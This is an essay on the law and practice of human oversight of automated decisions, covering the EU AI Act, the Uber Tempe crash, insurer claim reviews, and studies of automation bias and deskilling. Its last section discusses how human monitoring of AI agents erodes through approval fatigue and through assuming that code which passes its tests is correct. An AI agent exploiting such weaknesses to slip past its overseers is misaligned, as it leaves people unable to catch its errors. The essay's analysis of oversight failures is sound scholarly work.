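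To show that someone wrongly followed a machine, a court also has to know what the right answer was. In a hiring example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider sets a fairness threshold that requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is below the threshold. The overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind her to the provider's figure, so there may be no agreed right answer that she missed.

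A clause that warns only against trusting the machine too much may also lead overseers to reject good outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this to keep decisions in human hands. They proposed that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, covering every relevant bias, because they thought the Act was unlikely to be amended soon. The Omnibus amended the Act a year later but left this clause unchanged.

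A provider or deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Act sets no penalty for the overseer as such. However, its definition of a deployer includes individuals who use a system in their work, so a self-employed doctor who buys a diagnostic system could be both deployer and overseer.

### Britain and California

The United Kingdom has replaced its own version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about what counts.

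The new rules also allow more automation than the old ones, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation can now automate most significant decisions if it tells the people affected, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention. These safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved, so a claimant could be worse off with a half-attentive caseworker than with none. If the office persuades a court that the caseworker's glance at the score was meaningful, the claimant loses the right to have another human look at the decision.

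California is more precise about what the human must do. Its law SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use software to review requests for treatment, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the requesting clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

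A comparable rule for the benefits office would require the caseworker to read the wage record before stopping a payment. But SB 1120 sets no minimum review time per case, so an insurer could give a reviewer the whole file and too little time to read it. The duty falls on the insurer, which state regulators can penalise, and a health plan that deliberately breaks the rule commits a crime. California's September 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions applies the same principle to employment and places the duty on the employer.

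### Pilots and weapons

An older American rule places responsibility on an individual. Under 14 CFR 91.3, a federal aviation regulation, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as necessary, but may have to send the regulator a written report afterwards. A pilot who operates an aircraft carelessly can lose their licence.

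This rule gives the pilot authority as well as responsibility, since nobody at the airline can lawfully overrule the pilot in the air. To treat its caseworker the same way, an office would have to let her reject any score without her manager's permission. But a pilot can have legal authority without physical control, and the regulation makes no exception for a pilot whose automation misleads or works against them.

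Military rules are less specific. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. Sparrow's aircraft, which chooses its own targets, could therefore meet the requirement if senior officials decided that launching it involved enough judgement. Those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Military courts can try them for crimes, but war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, which would be hard to prove against a commander who never expected the aircraft to attack surrendering soldiers.

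There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons, though states have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts has worked on draft wording about human judgement and control, and is due to report to a conference of the convention's members in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement that most others want. A treaty would bind states, and each would still have to decide how to treat an individual operator.

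### How liability reaches the individual

Except for the rules on pilots and military personnel, these laws put their duties on organisations. A person who suffers harm can still sue the overseer for negligence, prosecutors can charge her, a professional body can take away her licence, and her employer can dismiss her. None of them needs to show that she breached the AI Act or the GDPR.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, explains what counts as negligence with a test that the American judge Learned Hand devised. A person is negligent if she omits a precaution whose burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*):

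*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that 2 in every 100 high scores are based on someone else's wages, and that a wrongly stopped payment costs the claimant €900. The expected loss is 0.02 × €900, or €18 a case. A caseworker who can check the wage record in ten minutes, at a cost of €6, is negligent if she doesn't. She isn't negligent if another agency holds the record and each request costs €40. But the office could have had the record put on her screen for €30,000, or €3 a case over 10,000 cases. With her ten minutes added, the check would have cost €9 a case, which is less than the expected loss, so the office was negligent.

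Htin doubts that the test works for systems that detect what people can't. If a hospital buys a system because it finds tumours in patterns of pixels that no doctor can see, the burden of verifying its output "effectively approaches infinity", so under the test a doctor who fails to verify it isn't negligent. This seems right about checking the pixels, but a doctor can often order another scan or a biopsy, and the burden of doing so is ordinary.

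Htin also argues that a law that requires people to do what they can't reliably do makes a breach of duty inevitable. This goes too far as an account of the AI Act, because the Act puts the duty on the provider and the deployer, and negligence law requires the overseer only to act as a reasonable person in that position would have. Htin is more convincing about hindsight. A court that knows the score was wrong may find it hard to believe that a reasonable caseworker would have missed the error, particularly if nobody can explain how the system went wrong.

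Criminal law applies most directly to drivers, because traffic law generally treats the person at the wheel as the driver even when software is steering. For many offences, prosecutors need to prove only carelessness or recklessness, not intent to harm. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Htin reports that Uber settled with the victim's family. An injured person can also sue the driver, though an insurer usually pays. Some newer laws protect the user of a car while it drives itself.

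A patient can sue a clinician for malpractice, and the court compares her conduct with what reasonably competent clinicians in the same field would have done. She may fall below that standard by following the system's output when it is wrong or by rejecting it when it is right. The hospital or an insurer often pays the damages, but in the United States a national database records the payment under her name, and hospitals check it when they hire. Her licensing body can also restrict or remove her licence, even if no patient has sued. Criminal charges are rare and usually require a gross failure. Some writers call a clinician in this position a "liability sink", because she absorbs the liability for harm that a faulty system helped cause.

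**The employee.** The benefits caseworker has no professional licence to lose, and a claimant who sues will probably sue the office, which has more money and is vicariously liable for her negligence. In some countries, the office can then try to recover the money from her. In the English case *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver injured his father while they were both at work. The employer's insurer paid the father, then successfully sued the son in the employer's name. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims in ordinary cases, and German courts generally don't make employees pay if they were only slightly careless.

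The caseworker is more likely to lose her job. In Britain, an employer can fairly dismiss someone for misconduct if, after a reasonable investigation, it honestly and reasonably believes she is guilty, even if that belief later proves wrong. No claimant has to sue and no court has to find her negligent. A tribunal may review the dismissal, but it decides whether the employer acted reasonably, not whether she was to blame. So the office that decided what she could see on her screen is also the first to judge whether she should have noticed the error.

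## When the human cannot change the outcome

Noticing an error helps only if the overseer can still do something about it. She may have too little time or no authority to refuse. Her employer may punish refusals, or every option on her screen may lead to the same harm. The best-documented case of too little time is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. It is a difficult case because the driver ran out of time partly by not watching the road.

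### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a street away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental system that did all the driving. Uber's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel as a human on the loop, which meant she had to watch the road and the system and take over in an emergency.

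The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign blame. Its investigators reconstructed the last six seconds before the collision from the car's data and a camera facing the driver.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
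|---|---|---|
| About 6 | – | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | The system classifies her as an unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
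| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, standing still and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; it is too late to steer around it, and the system holds off braking for one second |
| About 1 | – | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | An alarm sounds, and the system plans to slow down gradually |
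| 0.02 | 39.0 | Vasquez turns the wheel, which switches the system off |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system failed to predict Herzberg's path. It predicted movement from an object's past positions and, for most objects, a typical goal such as following a lane. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions. Its possible goals for a pedestrian also did not include crossing the road outside a crosswalk. For about four seconds, it therefore treated Herzberg, as she walked across the road, as a series of new objects that were standing still or moving along the next lane.

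When the system finally recognised the danger, it didn't brake hard. Uber had capped its braking at 0.71 g, although police tests showed that the car could manage 0.92 g on that road. If preventing a crash required harder braking than that, the system waited one second to check that the danger was real or let the driver take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the driver when the delay began. If it still could not prevent the crash after that second, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

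Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not able to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British research centre got broadly similar results on a test track with a dummy. In Volvo's simulation, the driver would have been warned 2.5 seconds before impact, compared with the 0.2 seconds Vasquez got from Uber's system.

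### What an attentive driver could have done

Chiodo and colleagues stress that a warning 0.2 seconds before impact left Vasquez virtually no time to take control. That is true, but her job was to watch the road whether or not a warning came.

An attentive driver would have had a clear view of Herzberg from the moment the radar detected her. The driver might not have noticed her immediately, because the car was coming out of a curve under an overpass, and drivers in a curve don't usually look beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before impact, as Herzberg entered the next lane. According to the NTSB, full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time. It concluded that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

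The 1.9-second figure looks too low. The calculation seems to treat the car as moving at full speed throughout 2.1 seconds of braking, but a car covers less ground as it slows. The stopping distance is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration, or about 70 feet here. The driver would then have had about 2.6 seconds from the start of the straight.

On the other hand, Uber expected operators to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not merely because the system had misclassified something. An attentive driver would have seen Herzberg and then had to decide how long to wait for the car to react, with no indication that the system had misclassified what it detected. Any time she spent waiting would have reduced the two or three seconds she had to act. She would probably still have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but with less time to spare than the calculation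 suggests.

Vasquez was inattentive. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and company policy banned phone use at the wheel. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and her training had included dummies that stepped into the road.

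What she was looking at is disputed. She told investigators she had been using the tablet that controlled the system, but the tablet's data showed no interaction near the time of the crash. Billeaud and Snow report in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* that her lawyers later said she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If the lawyers were right, Uber's working practices may have contributed to her distraction. On either account, she was looking away from the road for about five of the last six seconds before the crash.

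Her lack of time therefore doesn't excuse her as it would excuse a driver who was watching the road when someone stepped out a second before impact. Like the caseworker who skips her training, she caused much of her own loss of control. But she did not choose the one-second delay, disable the Volvo's brakes, or decide to work alone.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual. It then gave both jobs to a single operator, which let it run more cars. Cameras in the cars filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber found 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed the rest. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk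 assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

After the crash, Uber kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and went back to two operators. It also installed cameras that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber could have made most of these changes before the crash, though it would have had to run fewer cars or do more engineering work. Vasquez could have prevented the death by looking up a few seconds earlier, but only Uber could have made the outcome depend less on her attention.

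### Who answered for the death

The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and sent the case back in a letter of March 2019. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further explanation. She also recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further, according to Fortune (2019).

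Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completed the probation, the court could reduce the conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. This wasn't quite accurate, because Uber had also given her the second operator's job, which required her to look away from the road to record events on a tablet. But she wasn't doing that job when the car hit Herzberg.

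Vasquez was the only one to get a criminal record, and Uber faced no criminal charges. Chiodo and colleagues go further, writing that both criminal and civil liability fell on Vasquez and that Uber "was absolved of all legal liability". But Fortune reported that the company settled with Herzberg's family, and Houck, in *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, adds that it did so quickly. A settlement is not an admission of negligence, and this one meant that no court ruled on the family's claim against Uber, but it did not absolve the company.

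### The handover problem

A driving system that passes control to a person only once it can't handle a situation tends to do so when there is already danger. The person then has to work out what is happening before she can act. The pilots of Air France 447 faced a version of this problem in 2009, when their autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic.

Designers can't assume a fixed reaction time. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control of an automated car, even when the handover wasn't urgent. Ten seconds' notice would be enough for many of these drivers but too short for others.

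Houck treats Uber's test car as "Level 3" on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of automation. A Level 3 car drives itself but may ask a person to take over. The engineer Philip Koopman points out that such a car need not warn the driver of every possible fault, or keep control long enough for the driver to take over. Jim McBride, Ford's expert on driverless vehicles, said that asking drivers to intervene instantly was "not a fair proposition". Several companies decided to skip Level 3 and build cars that need no human backup.

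These criticisms are strongest for ordinary customers, who buy the car so that they can stop watching the road, and weaker for Vasquez, whom Uber paid to watch it. But Uber's car still had the fault that Koopman describes, because it alerted her only when it was too late for anyone to help. If a person may have to step in within two seconds, she needs to watch the whole time rather than wait for a warning, and her employer has to deal with how badly people do this over long periods.

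### Authority that exists only on paper

An overseer with plenty of time can still fail if nobody has told her that she may act. Chiodo and colleagues describe how this contributed to the fire at Notre-Dame in Paris in 2019, though they acknowledge that the alarm system was not AI. A detector sent the message "fire" to the monitoring office without an exact location. The employee on duty was working alone on his third day. French fire alarms don't call the fire brigade automatically, so he sent a guard to check the attic, a climb of about six minutes. The guard went up the wrong building. The employee then phoned his manager instead of the fire brigade, and couldn't reach him. Nobody called the brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first alarm.

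Chiodo and colleagues say he called the manager partly because he lacked courage. That seems harsh on someone in his first week. He had a telephone, but he may not have known whether he was allowed to call the brigade on his own judgement. It would have been easy to give him a written rule saying that he was.

The benefits office could create the same problem by letting its caseworker approve a score alone but requiring a manager's signature to refuse one. Her "refuse" button would then only send the manager a request. If the manager turned her down, she would not be to blame for the stopped payment. If she never made the request, she might be to blame for that.

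Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had formal authority to decide claims, but reportedly decided hundreds at a time. In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, described a system called PxDx that compared each treatment with a list of diagnoses Cigna would pay for. If the treatment didn't match the list, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject it in a batch without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

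Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system checked codes for common, low-cost procedures so that the company could pay doctors faster, and that the review did not deny anyone care because it came after treatment. This answers the charge that patients went untreated, but a patient whose insurer rejects a claim may still have to pay the bill. Cigna's response also doesn't show that a doctor considered the claim.

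Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full time for the two months. A doctor could probably have opened any one file, but the doctors could not have read them all unless Cigna had hired many more people or sent them fewer claims. Each doctor therefore had some control over each claim but very little over the error rate. A doctor who signed without reading may be to blame for going along with this and for claiming to have made a medical judgement, but it is harder to blame her for missing a particular mistake among thousands.

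### A penalty for refusing

Whether a doctor could really slow down depends on what would happen to her if she did. In 2024 Debby Day, a former medical director at Cigna, told ProPublica that managers tracked how quickly doctors worked and threatened to fire her for being too slow. Cigna replied that it expected its doctors to do thorough, independent reviews.

A similar allegation concerns naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth that managed care for older patients after they left hospital. Its nH Predict algorithm estimated how many days each patient would need in a nursing home by comparing them with earlier patients. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the prediction, and later within 1 per cent. Former employees said staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

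One per cent is very little. Suppose an employee has 25 patients and the algorithm predicts 20 days for each, or 500 days in total. If the target applies to the total, she has five extra days for all of them, and one patient with an infection could use those up. After that, she can keep another patient in care longer than predicted only by missing the target or sending someone else home early.

UnitedHealth denied using the algorithm to decide coverage. It said the tool helped to inform families and carers about what a patient might need, and that doctors made any decision to refuse coverage by applying the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Both accounts could be true, because a doctor may sign every refusal while a target influences which cases reach that doctor and when.

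Patients have sued both insurers. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth, but allowed those for breach of contract and of good faith to continue, because the plan documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case against Cigna go ahead. Neither judge ruled on whether the refusals were wrong. Both cases are against the companies, not the employees who processed the refusals.

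An overseer who is penalized for refusing has more control than one whose button is broken, because she can still refuse. How far the penalty excuses her depends on how severe it is compared with the harm she could prevent. A caseworker who might lose a small bonus has little excuse for stopping a payment she knows is lawful. If she would lose her job, we would probably blame her less and the manager who set the target more. Penalties also tend to favor approval. An employer that counts refusals but not wrongful approvals gives her a reason to approve whenever she is unsure, and she is unsure far more often than she is certain.

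### Choices that make no difference

An overseer with time, authority and a sympathetic manager still cannot prevent harm if none of her options would prevent it. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how people feel about their responsibility when a system narrows their choices.

The study recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone that flew itself until something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera. A sound then signalled a handover. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six actions appeared. A simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the participant's group, and greyed out the rest as unsafe. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In the first nine rounds, the right action was always selectable. In the tenth,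 every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were on a seven-point scale.

People with one selectable action decided faster and more accurately than those with more, but felt less responsible. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. Accuracy and felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six actions. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change with the number of actions.

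The gain in accuracy is weak evidence about human oversight. Participants could select only the right action, so they could go wrong only by rejecting it or running out of time. The simulated AI was perfect in those nine rounds and would have done at least as well alone. A real system would sometimes grey out the right action, and a person left with one option could not correct the error.

Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but the final round makes this less certain. All six actions failed in that round, so someone with six had no more power to prevent the crash than someone with one. Yet people with six felt more responsible when questioned afterwards. They may have been thinking of earlier rounds, in which they could have chosen better, or they may have felt responsible simply because they had several buttons to choose from.

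The study has other limits. No real drones crashed, and most participants probably had little experience of flying drones or overseeing machines. They reported how responsible they felt, which doesn't establish how responsible they were, since an overseer may feel guilty about a crash she could not have prevented. The questionnaire also left out the organisation that deployed the drone, although in a workplace that organisation would usually decide how many options the overseer gets.

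Still, if two options are enough to make an overseer feel responsible, designers may be tempted to keep that feeling by adding a useless second option. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and argue that it should not satisfy legal requirements for oversight. For example, the benefits office could let its caseworker choose between stopping a payment today and stopping it on Monday. This would be an endpoint action by Chiodo and colleagues' definition, because her answer changes the output, but the claimant would lose the money either way. To judge whether a choice is real, we therefore have to ask whether any option would have prevented the harm, not just whether the options differ.

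Removing bad options can make oversight safer, but removing all but one leaves the human with no decision to be responsible for. In this experiment, leaving two or four options avoided that problem but brought no measurable gain in accuracy. Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require a human where safety depends on leaving her no choice. It probably shouldn't if the system is as accurate as the one they simulated. If a system sometimes greys out the right action, a designer could let the overseer restore an option after giving a reason. For example, if the benefits system greyed out "keep paying" for every score above 90, the caseworker could restore it by noting that the wages belonged to someone else.

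## When the human cannot tell that the output is wrong

The caseworker can restore a greyed-out option only if she notices that the wages belong to someone else. If she can't tell a wrong score from a right one, her control over the payment doesn't help.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants where operators now watched a computer run the process instead of running it by hand. Designers automated what they could and left operators with the rest, which usually meant checking that the computer was working and taking over if it wasn't. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so operators can't check its decisions as it makes them. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear why their judgement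 should be good enough to overrule the decisions if it wasn't good enough to make them.

Bainbridge also doubted that operators could stay attentive. Experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

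Operators also lose their skill without practice. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on operators who had learnt the work by hand, and that their successors would never learn it.

"Impossible task" overstates the difficulty of many jobs that involve overseeing AI. A caseworker can find out that a score is wrong without recalculating it, by comparing the name on the wage record with the name on the file. She may still miss the error because the score comes without reasons, she defers to it, she is out of practice or she has too much to read.

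### Outputs without reasons

A caseworker who sees only a score of 91 doesn't know what to check. If the screen also gave undeclared wages from a bakery as the reason, she could look up the bakery. Explanations seem an obvious remedy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested them on 101 radiologists in the United States.

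Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4: a plain diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a plain diagnosis. Neither the plain diagnosis nor the list led to a statistically significant improvement over working alone.

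In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 about 30 per cent of the time when they saw its reasoning, and 25 to 31 per cent when they saw only the diagnosis. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. When the radiologists saw a ranked list of diagnoses, they repeated GPT-4's wrong first choice 63 to 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because a list of alternatives looks as if someone has already weighed them.

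GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, in 16 of the 20 cases rather than 15. One more correct case could account for several of the 7.2 points. Among the cases where all three kinds of output were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference, but there were few such cases. Step-by-step output still had an advantage in a regression that controlled for whether the output was correct. The experiment is good evidence that step-by-step output leads to better diagnoses overall, but not that it helps a doctor recognise when the output is wrong.

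The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong advice, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. An explanation therefore helps the caseworker most when it directs her to evidence she can check. "Undeclared wages from a bakery" is a clear reason, but it is false in this claimant's case, and if she didn't have the wage record, it would only make the score more convincing.

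### Deference to the machine

Even specialists can show strong automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment measured trust in a supposed AI rather than a real one.

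A 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered, and the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to the other half.

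Assessors who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9 per cent with unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent with the planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the groups did equally well on the rest, the difference on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, which suggests a larger effect on those who read the bad advice. These physicians had more than 12 minutes for each case, far longer than many overseers get.

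The trial compared bad advice with good advice, not with no advice, so some of the difference may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. But wrong advice can also make people perform worse than they would alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy well below its level without AI.

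All the physicians in the Pakistan trial had received 20 hours of training, so the trial can't show whether the training reduced their automation bias. They still showed the bias afterward, which suggests that the AI Act's provision for overseers to "remain aware" of the bias may not be enough to prevent it.

Changing what the screen shows may work better. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and numerical rating from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

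This is encouraging because it warned physicians about particular recommendations rather than telling them to be careful in general. But the researchers had put the errors into ChatGPT's advice, and nothing would have led the other models to make the same ones. When a misleading case description causes an error, all the models may agree on the wrong answer, and the physician may see a green light. The caseworker would have the same problem if three programs checked her score of 91 using the same wrongly matched wages.

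### Skills that fade

Bainbridge's concern about fading skill now has some evidence from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible polyps on the screen during an examination. Doctors then used the AI on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

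Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648. This is a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. Other research suggests that AI adds about 8 points while it is in use, so a clinic that always used it might still find adenomas in more patients than before.

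This study used past clinic records and did not randomise exposure to AI. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. The study had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed at the clinics that winter could have contributed. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

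A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used AI, 26.7 per cent while they used it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. These differences were not statistically significant. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell back to 36.3 per cent without it. Their final rate was not significantly higher than their starting rate once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors.

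The two results may be compatible, because the Norwegian researchers did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change either, so any skill the Polish doctors lost may have been in spotting small growths. The Norwegian trial had weaknesses too. For example, every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. Together, the studies make it reasonable to worry that using AI erodes doctors' skill, but they do not establish that it does.

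Neither study measured how well doctors catch an AI's mistakes. It seems likely that a doctor who finds fewer polyps unaided will also find fewer of those the AI misses, but that would need testing. The Norwegian result for less experienced doctors is also relevant to Bainbridge's worry about later generations. The researchers had expected the improvement to last after they removed the AI, but it didn't.

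A caseworker is not to blame if her skill fades because of how her employer organises the work, unless the employer offered regular practice on cases without scores and she skipped it.

### Too much to read

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, so an overseer has far more to check than a single score. An agent may write a plan, edit files, call other programs and send instructions to other agents, faster than anyone can read. The overseer is often also the user, who wants the task finished. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents weakens a person's ability to oversee them.

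Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so testing before release can't catch every failure, and a person has to watch while it runs.
2. To do this well, the person needs to follow what the agent is doing, think critically and know the work.
3. Relying on the agent gives the person less practice at these things, and the amount of material encourages shortcuts.
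4. The person therefore becomes worse at overseeing the agent, especially in the rare cases where oversight matters most.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers assumed that the agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These assumptions save time and are often true, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the fault.

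Another is to stop reading the requests for permission. Many agents ask the user to approve certain actions, such as running a command. After approving dozens of harmless requests, the user may approve the next one out of habit, even if it would delete her files. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue". (She could avoid some of the requests by setting limits on the agent before it starts.)

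They give no figures for how common approval fatigue is, and counting approvals is not enough to measure it. A user who approves 95 per cent of requests may be tired, or that many requests may be fine. To tell which, researchers would need to know which requests were bad and whether users missed more of them as a session went on. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and planting known errors to see if the overseer catches them.

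*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no experiments of its own. The research it cites measured effects such as automation bias and overreliance, often in people using simpler systems than agents. It also cites initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from supervising an agent. The claim that these effects combine to make people steadily worse at overseeing an agent is an inference. It is plausible, particularly for someone who no longer does the underlying work, but an overseer might also learn which mistakes the agent tends to make and get better at finding them.

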